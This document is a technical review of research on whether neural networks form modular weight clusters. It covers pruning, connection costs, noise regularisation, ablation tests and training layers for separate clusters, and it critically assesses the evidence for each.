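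Changing the starting weights had a much larger effect. Pruned MNIST perceptrons with the changed starting weights had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffled copies and 8.88 for perceptrons with ordinary starting weights. In all 20 measurements on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the n-cut was lower than in all 50 shuffled copies, and accuracy didn't fall.

However, about 46% of the weight between hidden layers already joined neurons with the same tag before training began. Many of the weights between neurons with different tags also started small, and pruning removes small weights, so training may have only left existing clusters in place. The experiment shows that a perceptron can classify digits well with fairly separate clusters, but not that training favors them.

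Convolutional networks responded much less, though the researchers used milder multipliers for them (0.8 and 2.8). Before pruning, the small networks scored better than all their copies, but only narrowly (10.53 against 10.66 on MNIST), and none did after pruning. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not score better than all their copies before or after pruning. Because the starting clusters were weaker than in the perceptrons, these results don't prove that convolutional networks are less prone to clustering. Filan and colleagues say that regularization also failed to induce clusterability in convolutional networks, but they report eigenvalue results only for the small perceptrons.

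### Changing goals and connection costs

Biologists have been asking a version of this question for longer, because many biological networks are modular and nobody designed them. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules evolve when an organism's goals keep changing but share sub-problems. In their simulations, the changing goals seemed to guide a population toward networks that needed only a small change to reach a good solution to each goal, and these networks tended to be modular. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, the effect appears only when goals change at certain rates, and it can fail to appear in other types of network.

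Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether modularity has a simpler cause, selection for shorter wiring. They evolved small networks to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image both contained an object. They selected some populations for performance alone and others for both performance and shorter total wiring.

After 25,000 generations, the networks with a wiring cost had a median modularity (Q) of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for the others. Splitting each network in two to maximize Q put the left and right inputs in different groups in 56% of trials with the cost and in none without it. The networks with the cost also adapted faster when the question changed to whether *either* half contained an object, typically solving it in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

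The match between the groups and the two halves of the task is better evidence than the rise in Q, because networks with lower connection costs have fewer connections, and sparse graphs tend to have a higher Q by chance. Clune and colleagues found that random networks with low connection costs were more modular, regardless of performance. The connection cost also raised Q on a problem that needs information from all eight pixels and has no natural parts, though by less than on the problem with two halves.

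Filan and colleagues cite this work as their reason for pruning. An L1 penalty is also a connection cost, since it penalizes every unit of weight, but on MNIST it left perceptrons less clusterable than their shuffled copies. One possible reason is that an L1 penalty doesn't depend on distance, so it makes a network sparse without favoring connections between some neurons over others.

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduces brain-inspired modular training, which assigns each neuron a position on a plane and penalizes each connection in proportion to its length times the absolute value of its weight. With the settings from one of the paper's experiments, the penalty on a connection across the full width of the network is 21 times that on an equally strong one straight up to the next layer. Every 200 steps, the program also swaps pairs of neurons within a layer if this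 shortens the wiring. These swaps don't change the network's output.

One test task had two outputs that depended on separate pairs of inputs, and the trained network split into two unconnected parts. A network trained on a regression task with only an L1 penalty became sparse but not modular. Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%, though the error on one formula rose about tenfold.

Liu and colleagues judge the modules by eye from drawings of the network, without a score or a null model. This is convincing when a network falls into two unconnected parts. In less clear cases the drawing can mislead, because the method places connected neurons near each other and the weakest connections are too thin to see. Parts that look separate may depend on each other. A network that learned to add numbers modulo 59 had three parallel branches, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from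 100% to between 15% and 34%. The researchers interpret this as a vote among the branches.

An L1 penalty without a distance term may work better when a network has several tasks. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained perceptrons to compute five functions of two binary numbers, such as a + b and ab. They switched off each weight in turn and measured the effect on every function, then scored how strongly the weights' influence was concentrated on single functions. In the last hidden layer, the median score rose from 0.28 without a penalty to 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty. An L2 penalty had a much smaller effect, and the first layer stayed mostly shared among the functions.

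This measures what weights do, and Shi and colleagues did not partition the weight graph. Each function also has its own output neurons, which makes specialization near the output easier. But the result fits the polynomial experiment, where pruned networks trained with an L1 penalty were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled copies in every run. Perhaps penalties on weights separate a network's functions when it has several, and only distort the graph when it has one.

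Some constraints produce groups that an ordinary weight graph would hide. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose neurons feed back into each other and are either excitatory, pushing other neurons up, or inhibitory, pushing them down. A network trained to choose the stronger of two noisy signals formed two groups, with mostly excitatory connections inside them and mostly inhibitory ones between them. The paper uses a version of modularity that accounts for the signs of the weights. Taking absolute values, as Filan and colleagues do, would count the strong inhibition between the groups as a strong tie.

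### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, get modules by making neurons unreliable. Their test network has four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each output is a different nonlinear function of one input, so the ideal network consists of four separate channels. During training, they add random noise to each neuron's activity h, with variance

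σ²·|h|^α

Here σ sets the overall strength of the noise and the exponent α sets how it depends on activity. With α = 0, every neuron gets the same amount of noise. With α = 1, the variance is proportional to activity, roughly as in some biological neurons, whose firing follows Poisson statistics. With α = 2, the standard deviation is proportional to activity.

The researchers count modules by comparing where the neurons in a layer get their inputs. They take the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights, measure how similar these lists are for every pair of neurons, and compute the eigenvalues of the resulting graph's Laplacian. This resembles the methods that group flip-flops by shared neighbors, and unlike clustering an ordinary weight graph, it can find groups within a single layer. If 32 neurons formed four perfect groups of eight, four eigenvalues would be 0 and the other 28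 would be 1, so a large gap between the fourth and fifth eigenvalues indicates four modules.

The gap appeared with α = 1 and α = 2 but not with α = 0. For a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an expected error of σ² times the sum of w²·|h|^α over all outgoing weights w. With α = 0, the activity h drops out and this becomes an ordinary L2 penalty, which doesn't discourage mixing. Suppose two hidden neurons must carry inputs x and y. They can carry x and y separately, or carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, with the next layer undoing the mixture. The sum of the squared weights is the same either way.

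Linear networks did not form modules even with α = 2. For nonlinear networks, Qian and colleagues have only an approximate argument, so the evidence is mainly experimental. Stronger noise gave clearer modules but less accurate outputs, so they replaced the noise with a penalty of the same form, the sum of w²·h², which produced the four modules. Networks of neurons whose output levels off at high activity (tanh and sigmoid) became less modular than networks of neurons whose output keeps rising.

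The network could also learn channels that were not present in its inputs. When the task required mixing two inputs before applying the nonlinear functions, the network mixed them in its first layer and kept four channels afterward. When the mixing came after the functions, the network did it in the last layer.

Dropout, a form of noise whose variance grows with the square of activity, also produced modules in this experiment. This may explain why dropout tripled the difference between pruned MNIST perceptrons and their shuffled copies, from 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Dropout can't be the full explanation, since small convolutional networks trained with dropout and pruning still failed the test.

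These results are more convincing than a low n-cut because the task has a known correct answer, but they may be hard to obtain on larger tasks. The number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of channels. Learning that an output does not depend on an input requires comparing examples that lie close together, and these become rarer as inputs are added. If 10 examples cover the range of one input, covering four inputs equally densely takes about 10,000.

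Qian and colleagues also report a benefit of modularity. When noise was added at test time, networks trained with the new penalty made smaller errors than networks trained with an L2 penalty, provided they had enough training data. This improvement began as the modules formed. But the penalty was derived from the error that noise causes, so it might have made the networks robust even without modules.

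The other benefit is compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The researchers trained networks on a two-dimensional bell curve using only points where both inputs had the same sign, then tested them where the signs differed. Networks with a separate channel for each input usually did as well on the new points as on the old ones, while fully connected networks did much worse. The researchers built these channels in by hand, so the experiment supports designing modules into a network when the task's structure is known, but doesn't test whether modules that emerge in training bring the same benefit.

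### A language model with a modular neuron graph

Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dragon Hatchling* that modules emerge without a special penalty in a new kind of language model. Its neurons have only positive activity, and every layer uses the same neurons and weights. One trained matrix compresses the activity of all the neurons into a short list of numbers, and another expands the list again. The product of the two matrices gives how strongly each neuron drives every other. Because the layers share the same neurons, the graph has no layered structure to raise its Q.

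The researchers trained five models with 24 million parameters and 32,768 neurons each. They report the modularity Q for a group of 8,192 neurons from one model, which they chose as representative. They kept only the connections above a threshold, and Q stayed high and almost constant as they lowered the threshold to include more than a million connections. They suggest that modules help because a neuron can filter out weak, scattered input and respond only when many neurons in its own module are active.

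Kosowski and colleagues used random graphs and products of random low-rank matrices as null models, and for both, Q fell quickly toward zero as the number of connections grew. This rules out the chance modularity of sparse graphs as an explanation and supports the claim that the structure comes from training. But neither null model keeps the trained weights. The trained graph has a few neurons with very many connections, and a drawing of it suggests a dense core with a sparse periphery rather than separate communities. Rewiring the graph while preserving each neuron's number of connections would test whether those numbers alone explain the communities. Shuffling the entries of the two trained matrices before multiplying them would test whether the sizes of the weights alone could produce the high Q. Kosowski and colleagues report neither test, so the evidence that this model's weights are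 modular is weaker than that for pruned perceptrons.

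## Whether weight clusters have separate functions

A tightly connected cluster of neurons may not have a separate function. The perceptrons that memorized random labels were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, although their task had no parts to divide among clusters. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) cites experiments by Béna and Goodman in which even extremely sparse wiring between modules did not always give the modules separate functions. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues trained networks to form separate clusters and found no more task specialization than before.

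To find out what a cluster does, researchers can switch it off and see which abilities suffer, a procedure known as ablation or lesioning. Suppose a network recognizes both digits and letters, and ablation lowers its accuracy by the following percentage points:

| Neurons switched off | Loss on digits | Loss on letters |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 40 | 5 |
| Cluster B | 6 | 30 |
| Random groups of the same size | 15 | 12 |

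Cluster A's result alone would be weak evidence that A specializes in digits, because digits might just be easier to disrupt. Cluster B shows the reverse pattern, which rules this out. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. The random groups, drawn from the same layers as the clusters, show how much damage to expect from losing that many neurons.

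### Switching off clusters in image classifiers

Hod, Filan, Casper and colleagues ran ablations with matched random groups in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, which they first posted as *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. **Build a graph.** They use either the weight graph described earlier or an activation graph, which joins neurons whose activity is correlated across many images. An edge's strength is the square of the correlation between the two neurons' ranked activity.
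2. **Cluster it.** Spectral clustering divides the graph into 16 clusters, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet. They cluster either the whole network at once or each layer separately, using its connections to the neighboring layers.
3. **Split the clusters by layer.** The neurons of one cluster that lie in one layer form a subcluster.
4. **Draw controls.** For each subcluster, they pick 19 random groups with the same number of neurons from the same layer.

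They then compare each subcluster with its controls on four measures. *Importance* is the drop in test accuracy after ablation. The other three measure what they call coherence, meaning that the neurons in a group respond to related things. One of these, the *class range*, is the difference between the accuracy drops of the most and least affected classes. If ablation lowers accuracy by 30 points on images of 8s and 2 points on 1s, with the other digits in between, the range is 28 points.

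For the remaining two measures, the researchers search for an image that activates the group as strongly as possible. The *visualization score* is the group's total activity on that image, before the nonlinear function. A high score suggests that the neurons detect related features, since one image can activate them all. The *output entropy* measures how spread out the network's predicted class probabilities are for that image, so a low value suggests that the group is tied to one class.

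Two statistics summarize the comparisons. The Fisher statistic averages −ln p over all the subclusters, where p = (r − 0.5)/20 and r is the subcluster's rank among 20 groups (itself and its controls). Random groups would score about 0.98, and the highest possible score is 3.69. The effect measure uses the values themselves rather than their ranks. It averages 2x/(x + μ), where x is the subcluster's value and μ is the mean of its controls, so a subcluster that matches its controls gets 1.

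The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can suggest opposite conclusions. Suppose half the subclusters do twice as much damage as their controls and the other half do none, while the controls hardly vary. The Fisher statistic is then 1.86, well above chance, because top ranks raise it much more than bottom ranks lower it. The effect measure is 0.67, which seems to mean that the subclusters matter less than random groups, although their average damage is the same. A high Fisher statistic therefore means that some subclusters are unusually important, but not that most are, and an effect measure below 1 doesn't establish that the average subcluster is unimportant.

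### Important clusters without a class of their own

The table gives results for clusters of the whole weight graph, with the Fisher statistic first and the effect measure second. Bold marks Fisher statistics that are significantly above chance after correction for the number of tests.

| Network | Importance | Class range | Visualization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | **2.13** / 1.12 | 0.91 / 0.70 | **1.32** / 1.00 |
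| Small convolutional, MNIST | **1.29** / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.53 | 1.10 / 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | **1.50** / 0.68 | **2.12** / 0.41 | **1.46** / 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | **2.54** / 1.21 | 0.49 / 0.79 | **1.72** / 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | **1.91** / 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | **1.42** / 0.93 | 1.13 / 0.96 | – |

Every network tested for importance had more highly important subclusters than chance would produce. Across all four clustering methods, the importance result was significant in 19 of 20 cases, the visualization score in 15, the output entropy in 4, and the class range in 2.

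In VGG-16, ablating a subcluster did roughly one and a half times as much damage as ablating a random group, but the damage was spread more evenly over the classes. If subclusters specialized in particular classes, the damage would be less even than for a random group. The test for class range is one-sided, so this result counts as an ordinary failure to show specialization, with a p-value of 1.00.

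The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 are the exception, because some of their weight subclusters had unusually large class ranges, including with 8 and 12 clusters. But the class range partly measures importance, since it is zero for a group whose removal does no damage and usually large for one whose removal does a lot.

A cluster that detects wheels, for example, would not be tied to one class, but removing it should still impair classification of cars and trucks more than of frogs. Filan makes a similar point in the dissertation, calling the lack of class-specific structure a negative result that fits poorly with the usual view of neurons as detectors of meaningful features.

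None of these measures tests for a double dissociation, because each evaluates one subcluster at a time. The ablations already give the accuracy lost on every class for every subcluster, so researchers could use them to look for pairs of subclusters where ablating each one lowers accuracy on different classes. They could then count how often the same is true of pairs of random groups.

The clearest sign that clusters have separate functions comes from a small demonstration by Hod and colleagues. They trained perceptrons on the digit-adding task that Filan and colleagues had used, and plotted the pixels each first-layer cluster correlated with. Almost every cluster favored one side of the image, much more clearly than random groups did. A natural next step would be to ablate a cluster. If it handles only the left digit, the network's answers should still change correctly without it when the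 right digit changes.

*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 workshop version of this work by Casper, Hod and colleagues, concludes that image classifiers are "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The ablations support a weaker claim, that clustering often finds some groups of neurons that matter more than random groups.

### Other reasons a cluster can matter

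The random groups match each subcluster in size and layer, but not in total weight. If clustering only separates a layer's strongly connected neurons from its nearly idle ones, removing the strong group would do more damage than removing almost any random group, and removing the idle group would do almost none. The importance test would then come out positive even though the clusters differed only in connection strength. The results for VGG on CIFAR-10, with a high Fisher statistic and a low effect measure, fit this pattern. So do those for the small convolutional networks, which have some important clusters even though similar networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Strong neurons could also raise the visualization score, since larger incoming weights produce more activity. Comparing each subcluster with random groups of the same total weight would test this explanation.

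Redundancy is another possibility. If several neurons are near-copies of each other, a clustering algorithm will probably group them. Removing the whole group takes away the network's ability to detect whatever those neurons detect, while removing a random group leaves some copies in place. One image can also excite all the copies at once. The group would then look important and coherent even though it was a single detector repeated several times.

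Hod and colleagues give two arguments that redundancy is not the whole explanation. The first is that activation graphs should be better than weight graphs at finding copies, yet activation clusters were not reliably more important or coherent than weight clusters. That is true across the networks overall, but in the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout, which encourages redundancy, activation clusters had visualization scores about twice those of random groups, while weight clusters scored no better than random or only slightly better.

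Their second argument is that VGG networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should have fewer copies, often had more important and coherent clusters. However, the paper prints the same numbers for these networks in its ablation and visualization results, and Filan's dissertation repeats them, so at least one set must be wrong. The small standard errors suggest the numbers belong to the visualizations. If so, the Fisher statistic for the visualization score was lower without regularization in all four ways of clustering (for example, 1.48 compared with 2.34), as one would expect if redundancy had contributed to coherence.

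### Neurons with similar connections, inputs or effects

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, define a module differently, as a group of neurons with similar connections to the layers before and after. They argue that ordinary community detection doesn't suit layered networks because neurons in the same layer never connect to each other. Some circuit methods similarly group flip-flops with shared neighbors.

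The method starts by training a network with an L1 penalty and keeping only the connections whose absolute weight exceeds a threshold. It then fits a model related to the stochastic block model, in which each group of neurons in a layer has its own probabilities of connecting to particular neurons in the neighboring layers. An algorithm alternates between estimating these probabilities from the current groups and reassigning neurons to the groups that best explain their connections. For example, two neurons that both receive input from pixels 1 and 2 and both feed output 7 would end up in the same group.

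When the training data consisted of several unrelated inputs and outputs, the method split the network into smaller, independent networks. This is the strongest possible separation of functions, but the task made it likely. In general, two neurons can have similar connections without forming a part that works on its own.

Lange and colleagues ignore the wiring and group neurons that do similar things. They use four measures of similarity:

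| Measure | Two neurons are similar if | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | their activity rises and falls together across images | Upstream |
| Input sensitivity | changes to the same pixels affect both | Upstream |
| Output sensitivity | changing either one has a similar effect on the network's outputs | Downstream |
| Loss Hessian | the effect of one on the network's error depends on the activity of the other | Downstream |

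The upstream measures describe what activates a neuron, and the downstream measures describe what it affects. For example, one neuron might detect the upper loop of an 8 and another the lower loop. They respond to different pixels, so they differ upstream, but both raise the network's output for 8, so they are similar downstream.

The researchers also used a rescaled version of each measure, making eight in all. They trained 270 small perceptrons on MNIST with different kinds and amounts of regularization, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. In each hidden layer of 64 neurons, they found the groups that maximized Q for each measure, then compared the groups.

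The upstream measures usually agreed with each other about which neurons belong together, and so did the downstream measures. There was little agreement between the two families, though the researchers had expected broadly consistent results. Training reduced this disagreement only slightly. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it isn't evidence of learned modules.

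Lange and colleagues did not include a weight graph in the comparison, but some of their measures are similar to one. Input sensitivity in the first hidden layer mostly compares the neurons' incoming weights, and output sensitivity in the last hidden layer compares their outgoing weights. Spectral clustering of a weight graph and Watanabe's method both combine incoming and outgoing weights. These results suggest that the two kinds of weight may favor different groups. If they do, the combined clusters could be a compromise that matches neither the groups of neurons with similar inputs nor the groups with similar effects.

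Hod and colleagues clustered the same networks by weights and by activations. They compared the clusterings' scores but not which neurons each grouped together, and clusterings with similar scores can group neurons differently.

Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised Q more than L1 or L2 penalties did, while the number of groups hardly changed. They conclude that dropout makes the neurons within a group behave almost identically, perhaps so that one can replace another that is dropped. They suggest this may also explain why dropout made weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments. For the MNIST perceptrons with the largest advantage over their shuffled copies, part of that advantage might therefore come from redundant neurons rather than from groups with separate functions.

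### Starting from the function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object to clustering neurons. They argue that weights do the computing and that neurons can act as wires, so two functions can share a neuron while using different weights. They choose a function and look for the weights it needs, rather than finding a group first and then asking what it does.

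One method freezes a trained network and gives every weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. It then trains these probabilities on examples of a chosen function, with a penalty for keeping weights. It keeps the weights whose final probability is above one half and deletes the rest. The list of kept weights is called a mask. Inverting the mask deletes exactly the weights that the function needs and keeps all the others.

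In one experiment, networks learned to add two pairs of numbers modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a feedforward network and for an LSTM, which has a memory that it updates step by step.

| Weights kept | Feedforward, sum 1 | Feedforward, sum 2 | LSTM, sum 1 | LSTM, sum 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those needed for sum 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
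| All except those | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Those needed for sum 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except those | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

Deleting the weights for either sum ruins that sum and leaves the other almost intact, which is a clear double dissociation. Deleting a random set of weights would be very unlikely to have this effect.

Both sets of weights perform addition, however, so the network learned the same operation twice instead of reusing it. In another experiment, a network had to either add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. With only the addition weights, the feedforward network tended to add even when the task was multiplication. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar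 the operations are. A cluster in a weight graph might likewise reflect which inputs its neurons receive rather than what they compute.

They also tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, including a 110-layer ResNet. They trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more that each left out a different class, keeping the final layer's connections to the missing class. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but only a little on the others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to mistake airplanes for birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

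These networks therefore contain weights that matter mainly for one class, although Hod and colleagues found almost no groups of neurons that do. The findings are compatible because classes can share neurons without sharing weights. The masks also had an advantage, since the training searched for weights that were unnecessary for the other nine classes, while the clustering algorithm used no information about classes.

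That search could create a function instead of finding one, since other researchers have obtained fairly accurate networks just by masking random weights. Csordás and colleagues checked this by masking only some of a network's layers. If masking had changed the computation, the masked and unmasked layers should no longer work together. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The clearest exception was a very large network trained on the two sums. The masks were also stable, as two masks trained separately for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes overlapped by 93% (the number of weights in both divided by the number in either).

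Some of the subsets of weights that masks reveal are not modules in a useful sense. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on some combinations of simple commands, such as "jump twice". The masks deleted weights that the network needed for other combinations, even though all the combinations followed the same rules. Those weights served particular patterns of input rather than a general operation.

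A set of weights with its own function also does not have to form a cluster, and masks do not measure how tightly those weights connect. A researcher who uses masks can find only the functions they think to test for, much as Cakir and Malik needed a block diagram to find the parts of a chip.

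## Training layers to split into separate clusters

If separate wiring leads to separate functions, the effect should be clearest in a network whose clusters barely connect to each other. Ordinary training doesn't produce such clusters, but researchers can train a layer to split into them and then test what each cluster does.

In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (2024), Golechha, Cope and Schoots trained layers of small image classifiers to split into separate clusters and reported that the clusters specialized in different classes. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues extended the work to language models and at first made the same claim. They later revised the paper, renamed it *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, and concluded that the clusters "do not yield the interpretability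 benefits that were expected". In July 2025, Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper because some of its interpretations were incorrect and the techniques had not scaled well.

### Scoring a single layer

Golechha and colleagues score one weight matrix at a time. A weight matrix is the table of weights that connect one layer's neurons, here called the inputs, to the next layer's, the outputs. The researchers divide the inputs into k clusters and the outputs into k clusters, and pair each input cluster with an output cluster. The within-cluster weight share is then

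C = (sum of w² over weights inside a pair) / (sum of w² over all weights in the matrix)

With C = 1, no weight crosses from one pair to another. (The researchers call this measure "clusterability", but it is not the n-cut comparison that Filan and colleagues call by that name.)

Suppose a layer has 64 inputs and 64 outputs, each split into four clusters of 16, with each input cluster paired with one output cluster. The clusters divide the 4,096 weights into 16 blocks of 256, and four of these blocks connect paired clusters. If the clusters are unrelated to the weights, those four blocks contain about a quarter of the total squared weight. In general, k equal clusters on each side give k² blocks, k of which connect paired clusters, so the share of squared weight in those blocks, C, is about 1/k by chance.

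Squaring the weights makes C look higher than it would if it were a share of absolute weight. In the matrix below, the first two inputs and first two outputs form one cluster, and the last two inputs and last two outputs form another.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

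The squared weights add up to 72 inside the pairs and 8 between them, so C is 72/80 = 0.90. With absolute weights instead, the share inside the pairs would be 24/32 = 0.75. Golechha and colleagues squared the weights to penalize large crossing weights more heavily than small ones.

### Clustering both sides of a layer

Too many partitions exist to search for the one with the highest C, so Golechha and colleagues adapt spectral clustering to a single layer:

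1. Build a table of similarities between inputs and outputs.
2. Divide each entry by the square root of its row total times its column total, which reduces the influence of highly connected neurons.
3. Compute the first k pairs of singular vectors. These resemble eigenvectors, but each pair has one list of numbers for the inputs and another for the outputs.
4. Run k-means on the inputs' numbers, and separately on the outputs'.

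In the example, every row and column adds up to 8, so step 2 divides every entry by 8. The first pair of singular vectors is constant, so it separates nothing. The second is proportional to 1, 1, −1, −1 for both rows and columns, which gives the right clusters.

K-means runs separately on the inputs and outputs, so someone still has to match each input cluster to an output cluster. If the example's clusters were paired the wrong way around, C would be 0.10. The published algorithm doesn't include a matching step.

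The similarities can come from the weights or from the gradients, which determine how much each training step changes each weight. The reason for using gradients is that weights that change together probably belong to the same circuit.

### How separate ordinary layers are

For a classifier trained normally on CIFAR-10, the best C with two clusters was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance, and it fell as the number of clusters rose. Clustering based on gradients gave somewhat better results than clustering based on weights. Golechha and colleagues conclude that ordinary training produces "highly enmeshed" clusters, too entangled to study one at a time.

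They also measured Pythia-70m, a small language model. The last column of the table gives its scores after two passes of further training with the penalty described below.

| Clusters | Chance (1/k) | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Before the extra training, three of the five scores are below chance. That is odd, because an algorithm that searches for clusters should beat chance even on random weights. The two sides' clusters may have been badly paired, or these scores may have been computed for arbitrary clusters.

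Even the 0.6 may not reflect any structure. The chance level is 1/k only if the clusters are equal in size, which k-means doesn't ensure. If one cluster has 72% of the neurons on each side and the other has 28%, chance alone gives 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.60. Searching for the best clusters also inflates the score. The CIFAR-10 network's clustered layer has 64 inputs and 64 outputs, and a rough calculation suggests that spectral clustering would find a C of about 0.6 in a matrix of normally distributed random numbers of that size. Shuffling the weights and clustering them again would give a fairer baseline than 1/k.

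These results are compatible with Filan and colleagues' finding that trained perceptrons are clusterable, which meant only that trained weights cluster better than shuffled ones. Golechha's group asked whether the clusters are separate enough to study in isolation. Unpruned MNIST perceptrons cluster better than their shuffled copies by only about one percentage point, so they meet the first standard but are far from meeting the second.

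The scores are not comparable either. An n-cut on a whole network can be low just because the algorithm cut between layers. Such a cut does not affect C, which measures how a single layer's weights divide.

### Rewarding separation during training

To separate the clusters, Golechha and colleagues subtract a multiple of C from the error that training minimizes:

total loss = prediction error − λ·C

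If several matrices are split, each contributes its own C. The researchers fix the clusters in advance, so C changes smoothly with the weights and ordinary training can raise it. With brain-inspired training and the eigenvalue penalty of Filan and colleagues, the groups instead form during training.

Each training step shrinks each crossing weight in proportion to its size and enlarges the weights inside the pairs. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves C unchanged, so shrinking all the weights equally doesn't reduce the penalty.

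The main experiments use λ = 40, although the paper's list of settings gives 20, and the researchers found similar results for various values. A λ of 40 is very strong, because raising C by 0.1 improves the training objective as much as reducing the prediction error by 4, and a classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has an error of only 2.3. The network will therefore separate its clusters early, almost regardless of the effect on prediction error, and learn its task with whatever connections remain.

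In the 2024 experiments, the researchers trained each network for one pass through the data, found clusters with the spectral method, and then trained for ten more passes with the penalty. They later found that clusters based on gradients gave a slightly better start but no lasting advantage. They now divide the neurons into equal blocks in numerical order, usually before any training.

Before training, any block of 16 hidden neurons in a layer is as good a candidate for a cluster as any other, because the neurons are interchangeable. Swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change the function the network computes.

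The neurons in a trained language model already have different roles, so a good partition could in principle preserve more of what the model has learned. The discovered clusters gave no lasting advantage, possibly because the existing structure was weak, the algorithm missed it, or a strong penalty overwrote it. This result is therefore at most weak evidence against natural modules.

### How far the clusters separated

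Golechha and colleagues reached a C of 0.99 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with four clusters, and the networks performed about as well as ordinary ones. In a 64-by-64 layer, a C of 0.99 means that a typical weight between clusters is about 6% as large as a typical weight inside a cluster.

A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 perfectly while C reached 1 in every component. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that an ordinary transformer did modular addition with an algorithm that represents numbers as sine and cosine waves. The sizes of the waves in the separated transformer's number representations suggest that it learned the same algorithm, so separating the weights doesn't seem to have changed how it adds.

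The researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on Wikipedia text and penalized its neuron layers. Each neuron layer in a transformer has an input matrix, which reads from the residual stream, and an output matrix, which writes back to it. They raised C in each matrix separately until C stopped improving or performance began to fall. In every layer but the first, the input matrix could be split further than the output matrix.

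The high scores for Pythia-70m show that the penalty can also separate weights that began close to chance, but not whether ordinary training divides a network's work into modules. Because the penalty works with arbitrary clusters, a high C afterward isn't evidence that those clusters were already there.

The loss in performance seems to grow with the difficulty of the task. A version of Google's Gemma model with about a billion parameters did worse on chemistry questions after the researchers trained it for separation. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) used the penalty as a baseline on larger image datasets and reports that it lowered accuracy. That paper promotes a rival method, which may have biased the comparison, but some loss is to be expected. A layer with k completely separate clusters of equal size uses only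 1/k of its weights, and a hard task may require the others.

### Switching clusters on and off

Golechha and colleagues tested whether one cluster is sufficient for a task by setting the activity of every other cluster in the layer to zero ("cluster on"). They tested whether it is necessary by setting only that cluster's activity to zero ("cluster off").

The clusters in the CIFAR-10 network appear to specialize. One of the four could identify deer with the other three switched off, and the network could not identify deer without it. Another cluster was sufficient and necessary for identifying trucks. A third mainly handled ships but also helped with airplanes and birds, and the researchers speculated that this was because all three have a pointed front.

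But with ten classes and four clusters, some classes may depend heavily on one cluster by chance, so the clusters should be compared with equal blocks of neurons in an ordinary network. According to Rossigneux and Haroun, the revised paper found that the clusters did not reliably specialize more than those in networks trained without the penalty. The tests may also have used training images. The network had over 95% accuracy on every class before the tests, but it has a single convolutional layer with 16 channels, and networks that small usually do much worse on new CIFAR-10 images. If the tests did use training images, some clusters may have memorized particular images of deer or trucks.

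The negative result was clearer in the Gemma experiment, where the clusters did not specialize in topics. The researchers tested this by sorting chemistry questions by topic at two levels of detail and switching clusters on and off.

For GPT-2, the paper counts how many of the four clusters could each produce the right answer alone, using only predictions that the intact model got right. Its main text and an appendix interpret the results in opposite ways. According to the main text, usually only one or two clusters could do so in the separated model, while three or four often could in the ordinary model. According to the appendix, three clusters often could in the separated model, while often none could in the ordinary model.

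When only one cluster of layer 5 was switched on, the separated GPT-2 failed on about 80% of examples, whichever cluster it was, while the ordinary model did much better. The separated clusters were therefore less capable on their own, perhaps because they had divided up the work, or perhaps because the penalty had left each one too weak to help much.

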